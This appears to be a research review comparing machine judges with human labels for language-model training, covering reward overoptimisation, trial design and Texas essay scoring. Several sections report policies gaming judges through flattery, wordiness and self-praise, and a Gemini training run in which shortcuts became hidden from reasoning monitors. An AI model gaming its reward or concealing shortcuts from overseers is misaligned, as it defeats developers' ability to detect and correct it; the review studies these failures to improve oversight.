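Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before the quality of its answers falls. This required more quality judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they took a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and fitted smaller reward models to the labels. They then either selected answers that scored well on the smaller models or trained a policy to produce them.

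The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well, one for picking the best of n answers and one for reinforcement learning:

R = d × (α − β × d) (best of n)

R = d × (α − β × log d) (reinforcement learning)

R is the gain in gold score. The distance d measures how far the answers have moved from what the starting policy would write, and is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Picking the best of 16 answers gives a d of about 1.35, and the best of 1,000 gives 2.43. In the simple case with normal errors, quality rises almost in proportion to d, so the formula would have only an α term. The β term accounts for quality falling short of that rise. Gao and colleagues think the shortfall comes mostly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

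With best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at a distance of d = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

Larger reward models slowed the decline in gold score, and more labels also helped. With a policy five times as large, the gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting policy. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy had the same effect as stopping training early, since it limited the distance but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

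All these models were tiny by current standards, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas may break down once models can manipulate the scorer. But the general pattern also appears when developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits this method too, using GPT-4's verdicts as a substitute for true quality. A correction for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

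The 2022 paper had no neat formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one by treating training as a choice among normally distributed answers, much like the best-of-16 example. They prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (the square of d), M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a typical prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm limits the gain. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth and up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this form fitted the results closely.

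The logarithm weakens one argument for AI feedback, that machine labels are cheap enough for a developer to buy far more of them. If the gain from M comparisons grows with √(log M), going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 22%. The theory also assumes that the labels, though noisy, reflect true quality. If the judge has a blind spot, a reward model trained on a million of its labels will reproduce it more accurately than one trained on 10,000.

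### Training on a language-model judge

These experiments used another model's score as the "truth". Goel and colleagues provide better evidence because people judged the result. They trained a model to write research plans, and a frozen copy of the starting model checked each plan against a rubric of ten requirements. Longer plans have more chances to satisfy a requirement, and in early runs the plans grew so much that the researchers penalised any plan over 750 words.

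The judge's scores rose throughout training. Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model that took no part in the training, also gave the plans better scores at first, but from about step 120 its scores began to diverge from the judge's. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have fooled the judge. The researchers therefore used the policy from step 100 for their main results. Experts, who preferred its plans overall in 70% of judgments, also compared them with the starting model's plans on separate questions:

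| Question | Trained policy's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

Training on a fairly weak judge did improve the plans, but it also made them needlessly complicated, even at a training step the researchers had chosen to avoid this sort of problem. The judge scored the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude scored them as less so. The experts' verdict on feasibility suggests that Claude was right. But the experts looked at only one version of the policy, so people might not have found the plans from after step 120 worse overall.

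*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a more systematic version of this check. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy's answers to prompts outside the training data. The paper correctly argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain why one judge's scores rise while the other's fall, because a fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount. But the effect of a bias can change as the answers change. If the stronger judge marks down long answers and training makes the answers longer, its scores will fall even if people like the new answers better. It is more dangerous if both judges overrate the same thing, because both sets of scores will then rise while quality falls, and the check won't detect the problem.

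*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

This account defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias while true quality stays level or falls. Its list of biases includes wordiness, flattery and "self-certification". *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a case that fits the last of these, in which trained models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to get higher scores from rubric graders. Self-praise had almost never worked in the hand-written attacks on AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge. Training may find a version that works, so a judge's resistance to a few hand-written examples is weak evidence that it will resist a trained model. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies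 learn to meet a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their answers gets worse.

A system can exploit a judge without changing the model's weights, for instance through repeated selection or rewritten prompts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reviews all these routes and cites a contract-analysis test by Wahi. The clean pass rate was 68.1%, or 32 of 47 cases, and exploiting the judge raised it to 100%. The review also warns against fitting a single law to studies with such different tasks and measures. The studies are good evidence that policies come to exploit judges, but a developer can't use them to predict at which step it will happen in a new training run.

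Many of the latest studies also use a stronger model's judgments as the ground truth. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to label the judges' training data and then to grade the policies trained with those judges. This is a clean way to study how errors pass from judge to policy, but a policy could score well with gpt-oss-120b and still annoy people. The maths study by Zhu, Truong and colleagues avoids this weakness because it had an answer key. It found that judges accepted one small model's wrong answers more often after preference training.

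*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how often a judge gives the same score to different answers to one prompt, which agreement studies usually ignore. These ties matter because a judge can be accurate enough for grading but too coarse for training. Suppose a training algorithm rewards each answer for beating the average of its group. If the judge gives every answer in a group 8 out of 10, the policy learns nothing from them, even if 8 is a fair score for each.

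### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also spoil the evidence that developers use to detect exploitation. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often shows that the model is about to take a shortcut, such as passing a test without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the written reasoning.

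According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26% over the course of training. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

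As a rough estimate from these figures, about 11 of every 100 shortcuts at the start were silent and 89 were open. If the total rose by 26%, those 100 became 126 by the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by only a tenth. The 61% drop therefore mostly reflects a change in how the model wrote about shortcuts rather than in how many it took.

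The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. But in a comparable Google run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty very probably caused the drop. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers who use a machine judge for live reward should be careful too, because a judge that can see the reasoning may reward a model for hiding behaviour they want to know about.

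### Do rewards based on human labels fail in the same way?

Replacing the machine judge with people wouldn't solve over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model's labels were correct by definition, but the gold score still fell because the smaller reward models had learned those labels imperfectly. A reward model trained on human labels has the same weakness. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reward scores that keep improving while the answers get worse, and models that become wordy, flattering or rigid.

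Human labels can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robotic hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, because the people giving feedback rewarded what they saw. The 2022 curves leave out errors of this kind, so if anything they understate how badly training on human labels can go.

People and machine judges make different mistakes. Human raters would reject the empty answers that fooled several machine judges, but they might well reward a confident tone or a pretence of understanding. It is hard to test which mistakes do more harm under heavy training, because using people for live reward is impractical. At one minute per prompt, people would need more than 21,000 hours to score the 1.28 million prompts in Constitutional AI. In practice, the alternative to a machine judge is a reward model fitted to a limited number of human labels, which is also a machine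 with weaknesses that a policy can find.

Machine labels have one advantage here, which is that a developer can afford to refresh them often. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of training in k rounds, with new labels and a new reward model each time. If α and β stay the same and the distances from the rounds add up, the final gold score rises by

β × d × log k

Four rounds instead of one would add about 1.4 × β × d. New machine labels would keep the reward model close to the judge as the answers change, but only labels from people or an answer key can correct the judge's own mistakes.

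### New human labels during training

To justify using a machine judge for live reward, a developer needs human labels on the trained policy's own answers, in addition to any agreement study on ordinary ones. These labels are much more informative per answer. Suppose the judge with the blind spot picks the best of 1,000 answers to each prompt. People who read ten ordinary answers have a 1% chance of seeing an empty one, while people who read ten of the judge's picks will almost certainly see several.

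*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares a machine judge with human raters. Its three authors rated the harmfulness of 150 responses from 11 models without knowing which model had written each response, how far that model's training had gone, or what score the judge had given. The judge's agreement with the average of two raters was slightly lower than the third rater's (an alpha of .786 against .807), but its rank correlation was slightly higher (.831 against .822). In two of the three test environments, the judge scored responses as less harmful than people did, so the researchers trust it to track changes in harm but not to measure the absolute level.

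This result is useful, but it concerns the judge that evaluated the models. Training would have taught the models to exploit a separate judge, which supplied the reward. The 150 responses also came from many stages of training, so a single figure for all of them can't show whether agreement got worse as training went on, which is what a developer most needs to know.

It would be better to repeat the check at several points in training and report each result separately. At each point, people should rate new answers without seeing the judge's scores, and compare those answers with ones from an earlier version of the policy. The ratings show whether the judge still agrees with people, and the comparisons show whether the policy is still improving. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, so a 45% win rate for the newer version would be fairly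 strong evidence that quality has fallen, even if the judge's scores have risen.

Between these checks, a stronger model can do the routine monitoring, as Claude did for Goel and colleagues. A gap between its scores and the judge's is a good reason to bring in people early. People still need to check when there is no gap, because the two models may share a weakness. Goel and colleagues add that a developer training a frontier model can't monitor this way, because no stronger model exists, and would need human experts instead.

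If the developer also retrains the reward model on the new labels, they should hold some back for testing. Otherwise the policy will learn to satisfy the same judgments used to test it.

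## Training experiments with human and machine labels

Checks during training can show that a policy is getting worse, but not whether human labels would have produced a better one. Testing that requires training one policy on each kind of label and having people compare the two. Outside researchers can rarely run this comparison well. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it. Many new teams skip human data and use AI feedback.

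### RLAIF vs. RLHF

The founding comparison is Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), which Liu and colleagues still cited in their 2026 survey. It compared reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in conversation, and giving harmless ones.

The human labels came from existing collections of about 92,000 summary comparisons and more than 40,000 comparisons for each conversation task. Google's PaLM 2 Large produced the machine labels by judging the same pairs. For summaries, the researchers gave it a prompt that defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, then had it explain which summary was better before answering "1" or "2". They used soft labels, as in Constitutional AI, and averaged them over both orders of the summaries.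 They fitted one reward model to each set of labels and used each one to train a separate copy of a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

Three people ranked each set of answers, which included one from the starting model. The trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, so the researchers also estimated the win rates for answers of equal length:

| Task | Comparison | Win rate | At equal length |
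|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Machine labels against starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries | Human labels against starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries | Machine labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness | Machine labels against starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness | Human labels against starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness | Machine labels against human labels | 52% | 50% |

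People liked the policies trained with machine labels about as much as those trained with human labels, although the agreement rates alone would have suggested a worse result. PaLM 2 Large matched the human labels on only 78% of summary pairs and 69% of helpfulness pairs. Reward models trained on its labels were also worse at predicting new human labels than those trained on human labels, at 74% against 79% for summaries and 68% against 76% for helpfulness. The machine labels still depended on some human ones, because the researchers tried several prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs per task and kept the prompt that agreed best.

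On the harmlessness task, people judged 64% of the starting model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 88% for the policy trained on machine labels. The 12-point difference between the two trained policies is statistically significant. But a model that refused every request would score 100%, so these figures don't show whether the policy trained on machine labels handled sensitive questions better or just refused more of them.

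The study also tested live reward, in which PaLM 2 Extra-Small scored each new summary from 1 to 10 during training instead of labelling pairs for a reward model. People preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time (56% at equal length) over one trained with a reward model fitted to the same judge's labels. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model became less accurate as the policy's summaries changed, while the judge did not. This is encouraging for live reward, but the comparison had no human-labelled arm and provides little evidence about longer training, where over-optimisation is a bigger risk.

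### What a win rate of 50% rules out

Lee and colleagues describe the policies as equally preferred because their head-to-head win rates didn't differ significantly from 50%. But that doesn't show they were equally preferred, since a win rate of only 20 out of 50 wouldn't differ significantly from 50% either (p = .20).

A non-inferiority test needs a margin, which here is the lowest acceptable win rate, m. If the two policies are in fact equally good, the number of comparisons needed is

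n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (0.50 − m)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of accepting a policy whose true win rate is only m to 2.5%. The 0.84 gives an equally good policy an 80% chance of passing. Ruling out a win rate below 45% takes 784 comparisons, and ruling out one below 48% takes 4,900. If the machine-labelled policy's true win rate is 49%, these numbers rise to 1,225 and 19,600.

These comparisons have to be independent, but three people's ratings of the same pair are not independent of each other. If two raters agree 70% of the time, three ratings of one pair are worth about 1.7 pairs with one rating each. A study with three raters per pair would need about 470 pairs for the 45% margin, which means about 1,400 ratings instead of 784. New prompts are therefore a better use of raters' time than repeated ratings.

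Lee and colleagues collected ratings on about 2,000 prompts across all experiments. They report a p-value of .07 for the difference between win rates of 68% and 71%, which suggests roughly 500 prompts per comparison, although rounding makes this estimate very approximate. On that basis, the 95% interval around the 50% result for summaries runs from about 47% to 53%, which rules out a win rate below 45% but not one below 48%. At equal length, the interval runs from about 44% to 50%, so it doesn't quite rule out 45% either. The study is good evidence that machine labels didn't cause a large loss on these tasks, but it could have missed a small one.

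Even this interval covers only the two policies that people compared. A second training run on the same labels could have produced a better or worse policy. In another experiment, the researchers trained two policies on labels from the same PaLM 2 Large judge, one with a short prompt and one with a detailed prompt. People preferred the summaries from the detailed-prompt policy 59% of the time (55% at equal length). The labels from the detailed prompt had agreed with human labels slightly more often (78.0% against 76.1%), but the reward model trained on them was less accurate (74.2% against 77.9%). The detailed prompt may have been better, or that run may have been lucky. If two machine-labelled runs can differ this much, a 50% result from one human-labelled run and one machine-labelled run could also be partly luck.

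### The change of instructions in Constitutional AI

In 2022, Bai and colleagues reported results that appeared to favor machine labels. Crowdworkers made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. Policies trained on machine labels for harm were significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels, with little loss of helpfulness.

But the policies differed in more than their labels. Those trained on human feedback started from a model trained only to predict text, while those trained with AI feedback started from a model already trained on answers rewritten to be safer. The human-feedback policies were also trained on the older labels, which had probably rewarded evasiveness, but the crowdworkers who then judged them had new instructions to prefer less evasive answers.

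Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the new instruction probably lowered that policy's scores. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), another Anthropic paper, similarly found that less helpful models did worse on harmlessness because the crowdworkers had to punish evasiveness. The 2022 result therefore shows that a developer can change what a model is trained to do by rewriting a list of principles, without buying new labels for harm. To test whether machine labels are better than human ones, the researchers would have needed human labels collected under the new instruction.

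### A stronger model's answers instead of its labels

In many experiments with AI feedback, a weaker model such as GPT-3.5 wrote example answers for the policy to imitate, and a stronger one such as GPT-4 then labelled preference pairs. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the improvement came from the preference training or just from access to a stronger model.

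Training on GPT-4's preference labels often raised the win rate by more than ten points for models that had first been trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers. But for every base model in the study, training only to imitate GPT-4's answers worked as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the example answers and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. The researchers found the same pattern with Claude in place of GPT-4.

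The model that supplied the labels also graded the finished policies, using the same prompt. This should have favoured the policies trained on its labels, but they still didn't do better, which makes the criticism more convincing. However, the study didn't train a policy on human labels, and Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People find it much easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an excellent one, whereas a strong model can easily write one.

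This criticism doesn't explain the head-to-head results in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, because both policies started from the same model and learned from labels on the same pairs. It could explain part of the gain over the starting model, since PaLM 2 Large was much stronger than the policy it helped train. But on the helpfulness task, the researchers also trained a policy using scores from the starting model itself, and people preferred that policy to the starting model 66% of the time. AI feedback can therefore improve a model without help from a stronger one.

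### A few human labels among many machine ones

A developer can combine human and machine labels. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair and then trained a reward model on the labels. Where the reward model's scores strongly contradicted a label, the label was probably wrong or the pair was hard for GPT-4o to judge. People relabeled some of these pairs, the researchers trained a new reward model with extra weight on the human labels, and the cycle repeated. The final reward model then relabeled the whole dataset.

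The researchers tried this on Anthropic's conversations and on Reddit summaries, using human labels for only 6% and 7% of the pairs. These are the win rates of the trained policies against the starting model:

| Labels used in training | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on selected pairs (RLTHF) | 58.1% | 62.3% |
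| All human labels, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat the full set of human labels, but the human labels in this study were unusually good. Before the main experiments, the researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed the labels that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels. They then used the corrected labels wherever the method needed a human rater. The 6% and 7% of human labels that RLTHF used had therefore benefited from a correction that required every human label in the collection. A developer who bought only that many labels would get them uncorrected, with the usual rater mistakes.

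How GPT-4o on its own compares with human labels also depends on which human labels are used. On conversations, it was 6.5 points behind the corrected labels but only 1.8 behind the original ones. On summaries, it was 1.0 point behind the corrected labels and 0.2 behind the original ones. The comparison with the original labels fits the earlier finding of near-equality, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not people, chose the winners. These win rates also don't show which trained policy would win head to head, a limitation that *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes about its own comparisons with a shared reference model.

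Adding machine labels to human ones doesn't always help. Lee and colleagues combined the two for summaries and got a 71% win rate against the starting model, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. In RLTHF, the benefit depended on which pairs humans labeled. The reward model's accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% when the researchers ran five rounds on conversations without any human labels, but it reached 87.7% with selected human labels.

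Developers can also use a small human set to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it. If a judge picks the longer answer in 65% of pairs and people pick it in 55% of the same pairs, a developer can adjust for the difference in a much larger set that only the judge has labelled. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops a correction for data with many biased machine labels and fewer human ones, and reports that it produces better policies than pooling the two. Such methods need a trusted set of labels. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that if exact labels are missing or make up a negligible share of the data, the estimate doesn't converge to the right value, however much other data there is.

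### Whether newer experiments confirm the result

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (August 2026), a simple classifier labelled conversation pairs using a language model's internal activity, and people compared a policy trained on these labels with one trained on 50,000 original labels. They preferred the policy trained on the classifier's labels when both used an algorithm called IPO, but preferred the other policy when both used DPO, another common algorithm. The human sample was small, and the researchers estimated that a full study would have needed about 20,000 judgments. Still, the results suggest that the same labels can look better or worse than human ones depending on the training algorithm.

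Together with the results for GPT-4o, this gives the early finding some support but doesn't confirm it at current scale. Lee and colleagues trained a small model from 2023, and Xu and colleagues trained one with 3 billion parameters. A larger scale could help or hurt, because current judges make fewer mistakes but current policies may be better at finding those that remain.

### When the evaluator shares the labeller's tastes

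A machine judge may prefer a policy trained on machine labels because the policy has learned to produce what machine judges rate highly. Suppose two policies are equally good, but one has learned to add headings because the judge that labelled its training data favoured them. If the evaluating judge also favours headings, it will prefer that policy more often than not, and more comparisons would only make this false result look more certain.

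This circular evaluation is common. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared policies trained with its reward model, which was built on data labelled by people and machines together, with policies trained using earlier reward models. The comparison used ArenaHard, MT-Bench and WildBench, which all rely on machine judges. In *RLTHF*, Xu and colleagues reduced the problem by using Claude to evaluate policies trained on GPT-4o's labels. But judges from different companies can still favour the same kinds of answers, and Xu and colleagues prompted Claude to favour concise answers, which may not be what users want.

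*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had four machine judges and a group of non-experts compare a trained policy with its starting model, without knowing which was which. By majority vote, the machines gave the trained policy 63.3% wins and 13.3% losses, while people gave it 50.7% wins and 8.7% losses. The machines gave more wins mostly because people declared more ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the policy scores 75% with the machines and 71% with people. If ties are excluded, it scores 83% and 85%. The two groups agree well here, but a researcher could make either one appear to favor the trained policy more by choosing how to treat ties after seeing the results.

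Human evaluators can cause the same problem in reverse. If they come from the same pool as the raters who supplied the labels, they may favour the human-labelled policy because it learned their habits. The form of the feedback also matters. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that for 60% of pairs, raters' separate scores for the two answers disagreed with their direct choice between them, and that whether models were trained on scores or on choices strongly affected their evaluation results. A fair trial therefore needs evaluators whose standard comes from neither the human nor the machine labels.

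### A better trial

In the trial, two groups of people and a machine judge would each label the same pairs of answers from the starting model, following the same written instructions. A separate policy would then be trained on each set of labels. Comparing the two policies trained on human labels would show how much results vary when one group of raters replaces another. If the machine-labelled policy wins and loses against each of these policies as often as they win and lose against each other, the machine judge is behaving like another group of raters.

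Neither labeller should influence which pairs go into training. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) came close to this design by training a policy afresh on the same pairs with labels from a rule-based labeller and, separately, from a language-model judge. But it used only pairs for which the rule-based labeller had given a clear preference and the judge had given two different verdicts. Dropping difficult pairs in this way may exclude those for which the choice of labeller matters most.

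Comparing equal numbers of labels is cleanest, but a developer would usually want to compare equal spending. Lee and colleagues estimated that a machine label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, so one human label cost as much as about 11 machine labels. Prices have changed since, but the trial could add a policy trained on as many machine labels as the human-label budget would buy. If that policy does better than the one trained on fewer machine labels, the developer will know that the extra labels made the difference.

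The researchers should also decide beforehand which version of each policy to test. Lee and colleagues picked theirs partly by using a language model to judge which of four candidates beat the starting model most often, which could favour policies that score well with machine judges. Using the final version from every run, after the same number of training steps, would avoid this. Testing versions from several fixed points in training could also show whether one kind of label holds up better under longer training.

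Comparing the two kinds of label requires several training runs on each. Suppose chance variation in training gives the true win rate a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across pairs of runs. If the developer trained only one policy on each kind of label, no number of comparisons could rule out an average win rate below 45% with the same error rates as before. The developer would need roughly 4,500 comparisons with six pairs of runs, or 1,500 with ten. At ten minutes each, 1,500 comparisons would take experts 250 hours, which a large developer could afford. Ruling out an average below 48% would take about 30 pairs of runs and 14,000 comparisons.

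The choice between these margins depends on how much of the benefit of human labels the developer is willing to lose. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the policy trained on human labels beat the starting model on helpfulness 64% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy that won 45% of its comparisons against the human-label policy would beat the starting model 59% of the time, losing about a third of the human-label policy's gain in log-odds. A policy that won 48% would lose about a seventh. A 45% margin is therefore generous, and a developer should have a good reason for accepting it.

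The evaluators should be experts in the subject of each prompt who took no part in the labelling. They should see new prompts, with the answers in random order, without being told which model wrote each one. The rule for ties should be set in advance. The trial can also use an answer key for questions with checkable answers. Testing several subjects separately would show whether human and machine labels, which gave nearly equal results on Reddit summaries, also do so in subjects such as medical advice.

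### Rare harms

Win rates are almost useless for detecting rare harms. If a policy gives one more dangerous answer per 1,000 than the policy it is compared with, and that answer always loses, its win rate falls by 0.05 percentage points. With the same error rates as before, a trial would need about 23,500 answers from each policy to detect an increase from one dangerous answer in 1,000 to two.

Prompts designed to draw out harmful answers make the problem more manageable by making failures more common. Bai and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 64 such prompts for every model version they tested, and scored them with a model trained to predict crowdworkers' ratings of harm. But 64 prompts can cover only a few kinds of harm, and the scoring model could miss what the labelling judge missed. In a new trial, researchers should have people read the flagged answers and a random sample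 of the others. They should report refusals separately, so that a policy can't look safe just by refusing to answer. They should also set a separate margin for safety, because a high win rate can't make up for a dangerous failure.

Some changes may not appear on prompts like these at all. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) made a judge favour one animal and had it score lists of invented syllables or numbers written by a small model. The rules for the lists excluded the animals' names, yet the small model's preferences shifted measurably towards the judge's animal in 17 of the 46 settings that passed the validity check. The shifts were small, but some undesirable traits also spread this way in experiments with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer of the animal preference when the judge came from a different model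 family, which is a good reason to include judges from more than one family in the trial.

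## Machine scoring in use, and the human labels kept beside it

Exam boards have used machine scoring since 1999 on many millions of texts, usually alongside some human scoring. They have recorded faults and disputes that a training trial would be unlikely to produce, because a trial lasts a few weeks and covers a few thousand prompts.

### The machine as second rater

Starting in 1999, a person and a computer program called e-rater both scored each essay on the GMAT, the admission test for business schools. According to Syvum, a test-preparation site, the scores stood if they were the same or adjacent. Otherwise, a second person resolved the disagreement.

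*Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) describes two versions of this arrangement. In the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, e-rater's score counted towards the final mark. In the GRE, it only determined whether one human score was enough. If e-rater's score was close to the first reader's, the reader's score stood. If not, a second person read the essay and the two human scores were averaged (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014).

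Under the GRE rule, a biased machine raises costs but does little damage to the final scores. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014) deliberately biased the machine's scores. Between 5% and 8% more essays needed another reading, but agreement on the final writing scores went up, probably because more essays had two human readers.

In 2013 Zhang thought machine scoring was too immature to be used alone in a high-stakes exam. She set three conditions for that use: outsiders should be able to examine how the system produces its scores, the exam board should collect broad evidence of validity early, and quality control should catch faults before results go out. Two US states have since let machines give most of the final scores, and in one, quality control missed a fault.

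### How Texas routes its essays

Texas redesigned its STAAR school tests in 2023 and added far more written answers. The Texas Education Agency estimated that scoring them all by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that agency officials told legislators in August 2022 that they were interested in automated scoring, and published the details in December 2023, when they began using it. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it then hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers than the previous total of about 15,000 and saved about $9.8 million.

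The fullest public account of such a system is the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, which covers 9,690,388 answers to 16 short questions and eight essay questions. The scoring engine measures features of writing quality and meaning, and is not a chatbot. Its developers fitted it to human scores, first on answers from earlier tests and then on some of that spring's answers, and rescored everything with the second version.

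The engine scored every answer, and the agency sent some to people, whose scores then replaced the engine's:

| What happened to the answer | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| A person scored it as part of a random check | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| An expert scored it because the text or its scores were unusual | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| A person scored it because the engine's confidence was low | 16.3% | 16.5% |
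| It got an automatic zero and no person read it | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| The engine's score stood | about 70% | about 61% |

The confidence figure comes from a separate statistical model that predicts whether the engine's score will match the human one. More than 10% of answers went to a person because an answer qualified if its confidence was in the lowest tenth for either version of the engine.

The automatic zeros went to essays of eight words or fewer, essays copied almost entirely from the reading passage, refusals such as "I don't know", and a few other kinds. In third grade they made up nearly 16% of essays. Most probably deserved a zero, but the random check left them out, so the agency's figures can't confirm it. The agency did have people check one other kind of answer, those full of words outside the engine's vocabulary, and they gave a zero at least 97% of the time. The agency is now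 considering whether to stop sending those answers to people. That would be a reasonable way to reduce human scoring, but the agency would no longer collect the evidence that justified the change.

### Agreement in Texas

On the random check, the engine met the usual limits for every question. Its QWK with the final human scores on essays ranged from .81 to .92. The average gap between engine and human scores was at most 0.05 standard deviations for every group the agency examined, including Black, Latino and poorer students and students still learning English. E-rater's gap for GRE test-takers from mainland China had been 0.60.

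The routing also picked out difficult answers. These are the rates of exact agreement on short answers:

| Sample | Two people | Engine and final human score |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low confidence | 78.9% | 72.5% |

The comparison favours the engine slightly, because an expert had settled some of the human scores. On low-confidence essays, the engine's QWK fell to between .38 and .76. But people also disagreed more on the low-confidence answers, so many of them were hard for anyone to score.

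Routing doesn't catch every disagreement. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the engine's score differed from the human score on about one in ten of the short answers it scored with higher confidence. Two people would probably have differed on more of them, so this isn't a reason to distrust the engine. But nobody reread most of those answers, and a student with a wrong score would have had to notice it and appeal.

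### The dispute over rescoring

*Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (The Dallas Morning News, 2025) reports that the Dallas school district sent 5,420 tests for human rescoring in 2025, and 35% received higher scores, compared with 43% the year before. Statewide, scores changed on 28% of about 21,600 rescored tests. At one Dallas high school, rescoring moved seven students from failing English to passing.

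These rates come from tests that districts chose to send, and a rescore could only raise a mark or leave it unchanged. Districts also paid $50 for each test that didn't change, so they had a reason to choose carefully. In the random check of 2024, the engine's score for an essay's ideas differed from the human score on 41% to 51% of essays. If the human score was higher in half of those cases, human rescoring of randomly chosen essays would have raised 20% to 25% of the scores for ideas alone. A rate of 28% among tests picked by districts is therefore not surprisingly high.

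Third grade is harder to explain. Dallas sent about 450 third-grade tests, and 85% came back with higher scores, nearly 40% of them by four points or more out of ten. In the 2024 check, only about 7% of third-grade essays had a gap of more than one point on either of the two scores that make up the total. But the state had nearly 358,000 third-grade essays that year. If even 3% were scored much too low, that would be over 10,000 essays, and teachers who knew their students could have found several hundred of them. Or many of the raised scores may have started as automatic zeros, which were most common in third grade. The agency could test this by publishing how the engine originally classified those essays.

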